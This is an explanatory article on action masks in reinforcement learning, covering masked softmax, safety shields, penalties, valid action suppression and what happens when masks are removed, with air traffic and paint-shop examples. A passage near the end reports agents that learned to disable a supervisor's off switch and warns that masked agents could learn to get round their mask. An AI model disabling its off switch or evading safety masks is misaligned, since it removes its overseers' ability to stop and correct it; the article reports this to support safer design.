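# Hand-written and learned action masks for safe reinforcement learning

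## What an action mask is and what it can restrict

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a numerical score for the result. Over many repetitions, it adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score. An action mask specifies which actions the agent may choose from in each situation. Designers use masks to keep game-playing agents within the rules of a game and to keep agents that steer vehicles from making dangerous choices. Researchers disagree about where the criterion for allowing an action should come from: rules written by experts, calculation from a model, the agent's own experience, human feedback or the knowledge of a language model.

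The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, and a reward function that scores the agent. "Markov" means that the present state and action are enough to predict the next state. A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule the agent uses to choose an action $a$ in state $s$, and is usually a neural network. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, in which later rewards usually count for a little less. If designers know the transition and reward functions and can list the states in a table, dynamic programming finds the best policy directly, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains; otherwise, the agent learns by trial.

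Air traffic control fits this description fairly well. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) trained agents to steer two simulated aircraft through a sector of en-route airspace. The state contained each aircraft's position relative to its route, plus the bearing and distance between the two. The actions were to turn either aircraft 10 degrees left or right, or to do nothing. Each step lasted six seconds, the interval between radar updates in the UK. The reward dropped when an aircraft strayed from its route, when the agent issued instructions too often, and when the projected paths of the two aircraft came close together. A human controller can choose from many more clearances (instructions to an aircraft). Carvell and colleagues count 72 absolute headings in 5-degree steps and 12 relative turns.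 Route, speed and level instructions bring the total to more than 100 per aircraft, and it may approach 200.

### The mask and the masked softmax

Action masks were first used because a neural network has a fixed number of outputs, while the number of available actions changes from state to state. Designers therefore put every action that could ever be available into one list. For the video game Dota 2, that list has 1,837,080 entries, according to *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020). An agent that samples from a list like this will mostly pick moves that are invalid in the current state. Earlier game-playing systems already masked such moves, but the papers on them contained only a few sentences about the technique. Huang and Ontañón described it in detail and proved that standard gradient-based training remains mathematically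 sound when it is used.

Formally, a mask is a function $m(s,a)$ that equals 1 if the agent may take action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 if it may not. The policy network gives each action a raw score, its logit $z_a$. Without a mask, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. The masked version multiplies each term by the mask:

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(z_a)\, m(s,a)}{\sum_b \exp(z_b)\, m(s,b)}$$

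The sum in the denominator runs over all actions $b$. A forbidden action contributes nothing to it and gets probability zero.

Suppose an agent can change an aircraft's heading by −30, −10, 0, +10 or +30 degrees, and its network gives these actions the logits 1, 0.5, 2, 0 and −1. The exponentials are about 2.72, 1.65, 7.39, 1 and 0.37, which add up to 13.12. The probabilities are therefore about 0.21, 0.13, 0.56, 0.08 and 0.03, and the agent would most likely keep the aircraft straight. If the mask forbids 0 and +10 because of traffic ahead, the remaining exponentials add up to 4.73, and the probabilities of −30, −10 and +30 become about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. Masking doesn't change the relative probabilities of the remaining actions, so the left turn of 30 degrees is still about 1.65 times as likely as the left turn of 10 degrees.

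In code, programmers usually get the same effect by overwriting the logits of forbidden actions before the softmax. Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, set these logits to minus infinity. Huang and Ontañón use a large negative number such as −100,000,000, which makes the probability of a forbidden action practically zero. The two versions behave differently if the mask forbids every action, as discussed below.

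### Legality, safety and good sense

Nothing in the formula settles what a 0 should mean. In practice designers have used masks to enforce three quite different things.

An action is legal if the rules or mechanics of the environment allow it in the current state. In Dota 2, a player without enough gold cannot buy an item, and an agent that tries only wastes a move. Masks were originally used to block illegal actions, and this use is the easiest to get right because the environment's rules determine whether each action is legal.

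An action is safe if it causes no harm now and leaves at least one way to avoid harm later. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) formalise this in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. An action passes their test only if every state it could lead to is acceptable in itself and offers at least one action that also passes, and so on until the end of the episode. An agent that starts in a state with a passing action, and takes only passing actions, will therefore always have another available. For example, a turn that leaves two aircraft 8 nautical miles apart causes no immediate harm, but it fails the test if no later turn can stop them from coming closer than the minimum separation. Controllers require something stricter. In the task that Carvell and colleagues set, aircraft must stay separated even if nobody issues any further instructions.

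Their results also show that a legal action can be unsafe. Aircraft en route must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally, a minimum that *Solution space path planning* (2026) also uses for the airspace above the Netherlands. Controllers call a breach of this minimum a loss of separation. In a sample of 100 episodes, an agent with 37 turn actions caused nine losses of separation, while an agent trained with only five actions caused one. The simulator accepted every instruction in those episodes, so a mask that checked only legality would have allowed them all.

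Good sense is a looser standard. It rules out actions that are possible and harm nobody but that an experienced person would not take. Stappert and colleagues give the example of a company restocking its inventory, where a rule of thumb says to order at most twice the previous period's demand. Ordering more is legal and endangers no one, but much of the stock would sit unsold. A mask can allow only actions within some distance of what the rule of thumb suggests, which gives the agent a little room to improve on it. In the few states where someone has proved which action is best, the mask can forbid all the others.

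Published masks often mix the three, as do the terms used to describe them. *Value-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning Framework for Taxiway Routing with Hierarchical Conflict-Aware Observations* (2026) describes a mask for aircraft on the ground that rules out moves based on the taxiway layout, the aircraft's heading, runway rules, and whether another aircraft occupies the next grid cell. The layout check enforces legality, while the occupancy check prevents a collision. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026), Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues call an action "valid" if it is both applicable and free of catastrophic outcomes such as walking into lava, so their term covers both legality and safety. They distinguish validity from optimality, since many valid actions are still poor.

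Stappert and colleagues define two ways to combine masks. The first allows an action only if both masks allow it. The second ranks the masks and applies the lower-ranked one only in states where the higher-ranked one forbids nothing. This ranking is reasonable for two rules of thumb, but ranking a legality mask above a safety mask would be a serious mistake, because the safety mask would not be applied in any state with even one illegal action.

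### Penalties, cost limits, replacement and projection

Masking has several close relatives, and papers do not always keep them apart.

A penalty leaves every action available and lowers the reward when the agent picks a bad one. Carvell and colleagues handled separation this way. Their safety term had a weight of 2.0, against 1.0 for keeping to the route and 0.3 for issuing few instructions, so the agent could trade a close approach against a tidier flight path. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, call penalties fundamentally flawed as a way of learning what is permissible. In their setting, whether an action is permitted never changes and a single attempt reveals it, whereas rewards are noisy and need averaging. A penalty mixes the two into one signal. This objection is strong for illegal moves but weaker where the feedback is itself uncertain, as when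 wind makes it unclear whether a turn will keep two aircraft apart.

A larger penalty works more like a mask. In *VAM* (2026), a case study in chess, the agent receives a fixed penalty for a move outside the permitted set, and the attempt ends. As the penalty grows without bound, the best policy gives such moves no probability. But the agent has this policy only at the end of successful training, and until then it has to make forbidden moves to learn to avoid them. Krasowski and colleagues still consider such soft constraints useful because they require no explicit model of the environment, which can matter more than a guarantee where an unsafe action does little damage.

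A cost limit sets a budget for bad outcomes, separate from the reward. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises expected reward $J_R(\pi)$ subject to $J_C(\pi) \le d$, where $J_C$ is the expected cost and $d$ is the budget. This prevents the agent from trading safety directly against reward, but it limits only the average cost. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives the example of an agent that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost of 10 is well within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost four times the budget.

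The average can also hide violations that are concentrated in one kind of situation. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) separates a limit on the average over all scenarios, a limit within each scenario, and a condition on each single decision, which a mask enforces. Suppose the limit is a violation rate of 5 percent, as in that study, and there are twenty equally common scenarios. An agent that breaks the rule every time in one scenario and never in the other nineteen meets the average limit exactly. It would fail a limit within each scenario, and a correct mask would have blocked every one of its violations. But a mask can act only on what is knowable when the agent chooses. In the same study, the mask covers the corridor for a strike mission, while the agent has to learn from the cost signal whether a supporting flight will stray into closed airspace,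 because that depends on how the mission unfolds.

Replacement and projection act after the agent has chosen an action, whereas a mask acts before. Replacement checks the chosen action and, if it fails, substitutes either a random permitted action or a fixed one. Projection substitutes the permitted action nearest to the one chosen. It suits continuous actions such as steering angles, because unrelated discrete actions may have no meaningful distance between them. The table shows what the agent ends up doing under each method, using the five heading changes above and again forbidding 0 and +10.

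| Heading change | No filter | Masking | Random replacement | Fixed replacement (−30) | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| −10 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +10 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +30 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Random replacement gives the sharp right turn, which the network rated lowest, a probability of 0.24, three times what masking gives it. Projection puts nearly all the probability on −10, the edge of the permitted range. It also needs a tie-break here, because +10 is equally far from −10 and +30; the table uses the smaller turn. Krasowski and colleagues describe the same pattern for continuous actions. They also point out that under replacement and projection, the action the agent chose can differ from the one the system carried out, so the designer has to decide which to credit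 with the reward. With a mask over discrete actions, the two are always the same.

Papers do not always distinguish masking from replacement. *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly Lines* (2025) defines action masking as blocking an infeasible action and substituting the null action, which is replacement. But for an agent that ranks actions by estimated value, the same paper sets the values of infeasible actions to minus infinity before the agent picks the highest, which is masking in the sense used here.

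### Mask errors and the fallback action

A mask can mistakenly allow an unsafe or illegal action (a false permit) or block an acceptable one (a false prohibition).

Designers sometimes accept false permits to keep a mask simple. In the strategy game that Huang and Ontañón used for their experiments, they kept the mask simple by checking only which unit the agent selected and which unit it attacked. Agents could still issue impossible orders, but in a game this only wastes a turn. Designers of safety masks often accept false rejections instead. The test that Krasowski and colleagues describe approves only actions it can verify as safe, so it may reject safe actions but never approves an unsafe one, provided that the underlying model covers everything the real system can do.

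Some false prohibitions only reduce efficiency. The inventory rule above, for example, loses some sales in a month when demand triples. Others cause the danger the mask was meant to prevent, as when a mask blocks the one turn that would keep two aircraft apart. False prohibitions are also harder to notice, because the agent never takes the blocked action and so never collects evidence that it would have been fine.

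A mask with enough prohibitions, correct or not, can forbid every action. The masked softmax is then undefined because its denominator is zero. The version with a large negative number fails less visibly. If every logit has the same value, the agent picks uniformly at random among the forbidden actions. A system therefore needs a fallback action for when the mask permits nothing or a check rejects the chosen action. The null action may work on an assembly line, but it may not work for an aircraft, which keeps flying without new instructions. In the worked example, a heading change of 0 was one of the two forbidden options.

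### Where the criterion comes from

Masks can be designed by hand from knowledge of the domain or learned with a trained model, as Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) note in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*. A mask is hand-written if people set down its criterion for permitting an action as rules or code, and learned if a system infers that criterion from data, feedback or a trained model. The classification does not depend on the kind of software that computes which actions are permitted.

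Zabounidis and colleagues trained a network to predict which actions are valid from what the agent observes in a game. The agent can then do without an oracle mask, which is taken from the true rules inside the simulator. The network learned its function from examples, but people wrote the criterion for validity, because the labels on those examples came from explicit conditions, such as that descending requires standing on a staircase. If they left out a condition, the network would learn a mask without it.

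Straitouri and colleagues restricted actions using a criterion learned in training rather than written by hand, though they distinguish their method from masking because it filters people's choices. In a wildfire game with 1,600 participants, a trained agent scored every available action, and players with the filter could select only actions whose scores came close to the best. They did about 30 percent better than players without the filter, and over 2 percent better than the agent did alone.

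Reboul and colleagues consider an in-between case, building design, where each action refines a plan and only a long simulation can show whether the refined plan still meets the project's constraints. People wrote those constraints, but working out the mask for every possible plan in advance would take far too long, so the agent has to learn by trial and error which refinements the constraints rule out.

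## How masking changes learning, and what happens when the mask is removed

Policy gradient methods, a common way of training agents, sample actions from the policy and adjust the network's parameters to make actions followed by high rewards more likely. Huang and Ontañón proved in 2020 that this adjustment still improves the policy when a mask is used, even though the mask changes the sampling. Their proof also helps explain why an agent can come to depend on its mask.

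### Why a masked logit gets no update

Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and collects a total reward $G$. The training algorithm moves the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction $G\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. For a softmax policy, the derivative of $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ is $1 - \pi(a \mid s)$ with respect to the logit of the chosen action, and $-\pi(b \mid s)$ with respect to the logit of any other action $b$. A positive reward therefore raises the chosen action's logit and lowers every other action's logit in proportion to that action's current probability.

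Huang and Ontañón give an example with four actions, each with a logit of 1 and so a probability of 0.25. The agent picks the first action and receives a reward of 1. Without a mask, the update is +0.75 for the first logit and −0.25 for each of the others. If a mask forbids the third action, the other three each have a probability of one third, and the updates become +0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. The third update is zero because the mask replaces that logit with a constant, which doesn't depend on the parameters.

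The general proof starts from the fact that, in any given state, the mask either leaves a logit alone or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked policy is a differentiable function of $\theta$. The policy gradient theorem, which lets an agent estimate from sampled actions how expected reward changes with the parameters, therefore applies to the masked policy too.

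The guarantee covers only the masked policy. In the earlier aircraft example, where the mask forbade heading changes of 0 and +10 degrees, the probabilities of the three permitted turns are the same whether the logit for flying straight on is 2 or −10. The reward can't depend on that logit, so training does not push it down. If it is still 2 when somebody removes the mask, the agent will choose one of the two forbidden heading changes 64 percent of the time, including 56 percent for flying straight on.

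The logit of a forbidden action can also drift, even though it gets no direct update, because updates for permitted actions change the layers that all the logits share. *Strategies for Using Proximal Policy Optimization in Mobile Puzzle Games* (2020) describes an extreme case. Training with a hard mask went well at first, then broke down after about 1.5 million steps. The network had put all its probability on one invalid move, so masking that move left the agent with nothing to choose from. A softer form of the mask kept training stable.

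### Masks and penalties in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón compared masking actions with penalizing them in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent controlled a base and a worker. It earned a point each time the worker harvested a resource and another when the worker returned it to the base. Training lasted 500,000 steps, with at most 200 steps per episode, and each result is an average over four runs.

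The experiments used maps of different sizes because the agent has to specify the grid cell of the unit it wants to command. Usually only two cells contain a unit it can command, so a random choice is valid one time in eight on a 4×4 map but only one time in 288 on a 24×24 map.

Masked agents scored 40 on all four maps, reaching that level after 9 percent of training on the smallest map and 18 percent on the largest. Agents without a mask lost 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for each invalid action. On the 4×4 map, they also scored 40 with a penalty of 0.01, but scored zero with a penalty of 1. On the three larger maps, they averaged no more than 1 point at any penalty setting. Most of the penalised agents there had almost stopped taking invalid actions, so they had learned to avoid the penalty without learning to harvest.

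Masked agents earned their first point within the first 0.1 percent of training on every map, while unmasked agents on the 10×10 map needed between 1.6 and 3.4 percent of training.

Penalties worked better in a later rerun by Hou, Liang and colleagues (2023), *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning*, which used the same maps but trained for a million steps. With a penalty of 0.01, agents scored more than 30 on both the 4×4 and 10×10 maps, though they still did badly on the two larger ones. Some of the earlier failure on the 10×10 map may have come from stopping training too soon. The size of the penalty was still hard to choose, since raising it to 0.1 reduced both invalid moves and the score.

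The benefit of a mask depends on how many of the invalid choices it removes. In *Gym-μRTS*, Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) moved on to the full game, where an agent has about 50 million possible orders on a 16×16 map. Masking only the type of order, such as "move" or "attack", had little effect. Masking the details as well, such as the direction of the move, improved play considerably. Their best agent, which also had a better network and trained against more varied opponents, used the full mask and won 91 percent of its games against 13 other programs.

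### Valid action suppression

Agents trained without a mask are slow to find their first reward. They can also become less likely to take an action in states where it is valid, a problem that Zabounidis and colleagues identified in 2026 and call valid action suppression. For example, an agent may have to walk along a corridor and take a staircase at the end. The action "descend" does nothing in the corridor, so whenever the agent tries it there, training makes it less likely. Because the network uses the same parameters for the corridor and the staircase, "descend" also becomes less likely at the staircase, before the agent has ever been there.

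Their theorem makes this precise for a network that computes logits as $z_a(s) = \phi(s)^\top w_a$, where $\phi(s)$ is a list of features of the state and $w_a$ is a list of weights for action $a$. All $n$ actions start out equally likely. Let $s^*$ be a state the agent hasn't yet reached, in which $a$ is valid, and suppose that $a$ was invalid in every state visited so far. The theorem needs two conditions:

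- **Dominance.** In every visited state, $a$ is worse than the best valid action by some positive margin.
- **Feature alignment.** The features of $s^*$ overlap with those of the visited states, in the sense that $\phi(s^*)^\top \mathbb{E}[c(s)\,\phi(s)] > 0$. The weight $c(s)$ is the probability of $a$ in state $s$ multiplied by how far $a$ falls short of the policy's average result there.

Dominance makes each expected update in the visited states push against $a$. Alignment carries the push over to $s^*$, where the logit of $a$ falls by

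$$\kappa = \eta\, \phi(s^*)^\top \mathbb{E}[c(s)\,\phi(s)]$$

with $\eta$ as the learning rate. Let $K$ be the sum of these drops over all training steps so far. In each state, the changes to all the logits add up to zero, so the other actions gain what $a$ loses. The denominator of the softmax at $s^*$ therefore can't shrink below its starting value, which gives the bound

$$\pi(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K}}{n}.$$

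With 20 actions and $K = 5$, the probability of $a$ starts at 0.05 and falls to at most $e^{-5}/20 \approx 0.0003$. At the start, the agent would have tried $a$ about once in every 20 visits to $s^*$. Now it would try $a$ at most about once in every 3,000 visits.

The decay is exponential in $K$ but not necessarily in training time, because each push is proportional to the probability that $a$ still has in the visited states, so the pushes weaken as the agent tries $a$ less often. The theorem also suggests why a large penalty can backfire. The penalty widens the margin by which invalid actions do worse, which strengthens every push against them. That fits the strategy game, where the largest penalty gave the worst result on the smallest map, although the network used there differs from the theorem's simple one.

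Designers often add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the probabilities spread out. Zabounidis and colleagues prove that this gives the suppressed probability a lower bound of $\exp(-r_{\max}/(\beta(1-\gamma)))$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\beta$ is the size of the bonus and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. With the settings for their largest network, $\beta = 0.002$ and $\gamma = 0.999$, and a maximum reward of 1, the bound is $e^{-500{,}000}$. This is too low to offer practical protection, although the bonus may help more than the proof guarantees.

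The suppression experiments used three games. Craftax is a survival game with 43 actions, of which only five to eight are usually valid at any moment. Craftax-Classic is a smaller version with 17 actions, and MiniHack Corridor-5 is a set of rooms and doors with 11 actions. In Craftax, "descend" is valid only on a downward ladder after the player has killed eight monsters on that floor. Without a mask, the probability of choosing "descend" where it was valid fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, and it stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. In Corridor-5, the unmasked agent's probability of opening a door fell from 0.09 to below 0.001. Masked agents kept the probability of both actions at about 0.5 or higher where they were valid.

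Suppression mostly delayed learning in these games. After a billion frames of Craftax, the largest network scored 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one. In Craftax-Classic, it did slightly better without a mask, scoring 19.2 compared with 18.9. The gap in Craftax was wider for a simpler network, which scored 26.9 without a mask and 30.4 with one. Unmasked agents can recover once they have found enough staircases by chance, but an agent learning on real equipment would rarely have enough frames to do so.

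### Training the agent to predict its mask

Masking prevents suppression because forbidden actions produce no updates. For the same reason, the network gets no training in distinguishing states where an action is valid from states where it isn't. Zabounidis and colleagues measured this by correlating the network's internal activations in the two kinds of state, and found that the correlation stayed at about 0.8 or above in masked agents. Early in training, the masked network gave "descend" a probability of 0.3 to 0.5 before masking in states where it was invalid, and only the mask stopped the agent from choosing it.

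Their remedy is the validity predictor mentioned earlier, which they call a feasibility classifier. It adds one small output per action to the policy network, and training it also updates the layers it shares with the policy. In use, it permits any action whose estimated validity is above 0.5.

Most actions are invalid most of the time, so a classifier can look accurate while getting the important cases wrong. A standard correction, focal loss, gives less weight to examples the classifier already gets right. Zabounidis and colleagues go further and weight each action by

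$$w_a(s) = \pi(a \mid s)\,\bigl|\log \pi^{\text{true}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi^{\text{pred}}(a \mid s)\bigr|,$$

where the two policies inside the bars use the true and the predicted mask. They call this KL-balanced loss, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the policy would choose "descend" and the classifier wrongly forbids it, the two policies disagree sharply and the error gets a large weight. An error on an action that the policy would almost never choose gets very little.

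The new loss reduced the correlation between valid and invalid states to about 0.4. In Craftax, the largest network scored 43.2 with predicted masks, compared with 21.2 when the classifier trained with focal loss alone. In the corridor game, the agent did as well with predicted masks as with true ones.

In experiments by Zabounidis and colleagues, the agent with the classifier scored 48.8 with true masks and 43.2 with predicted ones, a drop of 11 percent. They report a drop of 2 percent because they compare 43.2 with 43.9, the score of the agent that trained with no mask.

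The comparison also weakens the case for the method, because an agent trained without a mask eventually does just as well if no true mask is available once the agent is deployed. In an additional experiment, an unmasked agent with a classifier also caught up with the masked agents after 400 million frames, and its predictions were just as accurate. The combination offers faster early learning, and better play whenever a true mask is available. Any agent with a classifier also has an explicit list of permitted actions that people can inspect and correct.

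The classifier was right 99 percent of the time, but in Craftax, predicting "invalid" for every action would already be right more than 80 percent of the time. If the 99 percent applies to each of the 43 actions separately and errors are independent, about one mask in three has at least one mistake.

### Removing the mask

Huang and Ontañón also tested agents that trained with a mask and then played without one. Their score dropped from 40 to 33.5 on the 4×4 map, to 25.9 on the 10×10 map, and to about 17 on the two largest. Huang and Ontañón concluded that these agents can still behave usefully to some extent, since the agents did far better than penalised agents on the larger maps.

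Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) came to a less encouraging conclusion in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. They used a two-player version of Snake, in which a player wins by eating all its apples first or cutting off the other snake. Their shield, a mask computed from a model of the game, blocked moves with too high a risk of collision in the next few steps. The agents used deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and normally picks the action with the highest estimate.

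One set of four agents trained with rewards that encouraged risky play, and each then played 1,000 games without a shield. The agent that had trained without a shield won 870, and the one that had trained with a shield won 698. The other two had trained with a shield and a penalty of 100 for each blocked action, so that their value estimates reflected which actions were forbidden. They won 776 and 741, more than the agent trained with a shield but no penalty, and fewer than the one trained without a shield. With the shield switched on, all four won between 906 and 925 games.

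Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties came too long before the danger. The shield blocks a move that could lead to a collision several steps later, so the agent never learns which later move would have caused the collision.

The table collects these results. For the four μRTS maps, the last column gives the best score across all penalty settings. The Craftax and corridor scores come from the largest network.

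| Task | Trained with mask, mask on | Trained with mask, mask off | Trained without mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| μRTS 4×4, points | 40 | 33.5 | 40 |
| μRTS 10×10, points | 40 | 25.9 | 0.5 |
| μRTS 16×16, points | 40 | 17.3 | 1.0 |
| μRTS 24×24, points | 40 | 17.4 | 0.5 |
| Craftax, score | 45.6 | −0.9 | 43.9 |
| MiniHack Corridor-5, score | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Snake, wins in 1,000 games | 906 | 698 | 870 |

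Removing the mask lowered the score in every row. The 2020 result looks better largely because Huang and Ontañón compared it with training without a mask, which had failed almost completely on the three larger maps. An agent that kept less than half its score on those maps after its mask was removed therefore still scored higher. On the 4×4 map, where a small penalty worked, the agent whose mask was removed did worse than the penalised one, as in Snake and Craftax.

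Mistakes also do more harm in some games than in others. On the 16×16 map, the agent without its mask selected an invalid unit about 165 times in an episode of at most 200 steps. Those moves did nothing, and the agent scored its 17 points with the few that were left. In Snake, one bad move can end the game. Invalid moves do nothing in Craftax either, but the player has to find food and water and fight off monsters, so wasted turns can be fatal. The score of −0.9 matches that of an agent that loses nine health points and achieves nothing. Zabounidis and colleagues list this score under predicted masks, but the agent had no trained classifier, so a bad mask may account for some of the collapse.

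The 2020 result is fragile even in μRTS. When Hou and colleagues removed the mask from agents trained in the standard way, they scored a little on the 4×4 map and nothing on the others. The forbidden logits may have drifted further because training was longer, but each study had only four runs, so the difference could also be partly due to chance.

### Training for life without the mask

Hou and colleagues traced the problem to the missing update. They compared the standard method with a version that Huang and Ontañón had called naive: the agent samples from the masked policy, but the algorithm computes the update as if there were no mask. The expected updates differ by

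$$g_{\text{mask}} - g_{\text{naive}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \frac{\hat{A}_t}{I(s_t)} \sum_{b\ \text{forbidden}} \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(b \mid s_t)\right].$$

Here $\hat{A}_t$ estimates how much better the chosen action turned out than expected, and $I(s_t)$ is the total probability that the unmasked policy gives to permitted actions. In the example with four actions, the naive method changes the forbidden logit by −0.25 instead of 0. The forbidden action therefore becomes less likely when the chosen action turns out better than expected, and more likely when the chosen action turns out worse, so the method doesn't reliably teach the agent to avoid forbidden actions in every state.

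The naive method worked fairly well in practice. With the mask off, agents trained with it still scored about 30, while the scores of agents trained with the standard method had mostly collapsed. Huang and Ontañón had been wary of the naive method because it caused large jumps in the policy and took 49 percent of training to converge on the 24×24 map. Hou and colleagues proved that it corresponds to a legitimate objective, which rewards the masked policy while adjusting the probability of forbidden actions.

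Another method in the same experiments optimizes the unmasked policy directly. The agent still collects its experience with the mask on, but the algorithm weights each action by the ratio of its unmasked to its masked probability, which corrects for the mask's effect on how often the agent chose it. Agents trained this way performed best once the mask was removed, but on every map they needed more training steps than the standard method to reach a score of 40.

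What an agent learns under a mask also depends on the learning algorithm. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose chosen actions may differ from the ones the system carries out, and treats masking as a special case. An algorithm that directly maximises reward finds the best policy for the environment with the mask in place. Q-learning can instead find the policy that would be best without the mask, but the proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. A mask prevents this, so the proof does not show that an agent like the ones in Snake will cope once the mask is removed.

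### When the mask has to stay on

Some researchers treat a mask as a training aid. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) notes that designers may discard a shield once the agent has learned an optimal policy, or keep it as a monitor if that policy has no safety guarantee. Discarding the mask is reasonable if a forbidden action only wastes a turn and the agent performs almost as well in tests without the mask. It is much riskier if the mask prevents harm. A policy can be optimal for its reward and still unsafe, because the reward may leave out something that the mask enforced.

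An agent can earn a good reward and still be unsafe without a mask. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent trained without a shield in a grid world with lava reached a reasonable reward but violated the safety rule throughout training. In air traffic control, where a single loss of separation is a serious event, designers should keep a safety mask on unless they have strong evidence besides the agent's reward that it is safe without one.

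Adding a mask only after training also causes problems. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) flew a small drone with a filter that replaced unsafe commands with the nearest safe ones. A controller trained without the filter followed its route poorly once the filter was on. Such a controller can keep issuing commands that would break a limit, and the repeated corrections make the flight jerky. Training with the filter, plus a penalty proportional to the square of each correction, made the flight smoother and more accurate. The penalty can also make the controller less dependent on the filter, but it doesn't guarantee that the controller's commands will be safe when the filter is removed.

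*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a study of robot controllers, likewise says that using the same filter in training and deployment is critical, so that the controller learns to avoid needless corrections. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained and deployed with the same filter can eventually perform as well as one trained to satisfy the safety constraints.

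An agent that has adapted to its mask may also learn to get around it. Langlois and Everitt tested this with a simulated off switch that a supervisor could use to stop the agent from moving. Two of their four algorithms learned to disable the switch before heading for the goal, because they took future interruptions into account. A masked agent could learn the same behaviour if it can influence when the mask applies, so designers have to check which states the agent seeks out as well as which actions it takes there.

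Training cannot replace a mask that uses information the agent doesn't receive. A feasibility classifier, for example, can learn only distinctions that appear in the agent's observations. The air traffic agents that Carvell and colleagues trained observed only where two aircraft were relative to their routes and to each other, so they could not learn that a military area ahead had just closed to civil traffic. A mask connected to the airspace schedule could block a turn into that area.

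## The case for writing the mask by hand

The basic argument for hand-written masks is that experts in many fields have already worked out which actions to avoid. A program can apply their rules directly, so the agent does not have to learn them by trial. For example, the closing time of a military area is already in a schedule. Similarly, traffic engineers use the permitted speed, the layout of the junction and the kinds of road user to calculate the necessary wait between conflicting green lights.

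A written rule also works from the first training step, when the agent would otherwise act almost at random. Nobody has to collect examples of collisions to write the rule. People can read it, argue about it and test it on cases they choose.

Stappert and colleagues also argue that masks can build trust, because managers often reject automated decisions that they cannot adjust, and a mask lets them put their own knowledge into the system. A company could instead train an agent to copy human decisions, but it may have too few skilled workers to copy, or a problem too complex for people to solve well. A company could even correct a trained agent by writing a new mask instead of retraining it. However, the study did not measure trust. Adding a new mask after training also needs testing, since the drone described earlier flew poorly with a filter that its controller had not trained with.

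### Combining rules in a paint shop

Their main example comes from car manufacturing. Cars reach the paint shop in random colour order, and every change of colour uses time and paint. A buffer with several parallel lanes lets the shop reorder the cars. At each step, the agent either stores the next car at the back of a lane or retrieves the car at the front of one for painting. With four lanes, it has eight actions. It observes the buffer, the next five cars and the current colour, and earns a point for each retrieval that needs no colour change.

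Stappert and colleagues wrote four masks for this task:

- The invalid-action mask forbids storing a car in a full lane or retrieving one from an empty lane.
- Greedy retrieval applies when a car at the front of a lane matches the current colour. The agent must then retrieve such a car.
- Fast track applies when the next arriving car matches the current colour and a lane is empty. The agent must store the car there, ready to retrieve it at the next step.
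- Greedy storage applies when the last car in a lane with free space has the same colour as the arriving car. The agent must store the new car behind it.

*Solving the Paint Shop Problem with Flexible Management of Multi-Lane Buffers* (Stappert, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) proves that greedy retrieval and fast track are both optimal. Intuitively, a matching car has to leave the buffer at some point. Retrieving it now adds no colour change, removing it from the later sequence cannot add one, and its place becomes free. Nobody has proved that greedy storage is optimal, so it remains a rule of thumb.

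The full mask combines all four:

$$m = m_{\text{invalid}} \oplus \bigl((m_{\text{retrieval}} \otimes m_{\text{fast}}) \otimes m_{\text{storage}}\bigr)$$

The two combinations described earlier are $\oplus$, which requires both masks to permit an action, and $\otimes$, which ranks the mask on its left above the one on its right.

Suppose the current colour is red, a red car is at the front of lane 2, the next arriving car is blue, and the last car in lane 3 is also blue. Greedy retrieval permits only retrieving from lane 2, while greedy storage permits only storing in lane 3. Combining these rules with $\oplus$ would permit no action. The ranking puts greedy retrieval, the proven rule, first, so the agent retrieves the red car. If that leaves no red car at the front of any lane, greedy storage applies and the agent stores the blue car in lane 3. When no rule applies, the agent chooses freely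 among the valid actions.

On the largest buffer, with eight lanes of eight places, agents with all four masks caused about half as many colour changes as agents with none, but masking made almost no difference on the smallest, with two lanes of two. Masking also sped up learning. In a test with ten colours and a 4×4 buffer, the unmasked agent needed 500,000 steps to reach a positive reward, while agents with the invalid-action mask earned one from the first episode.

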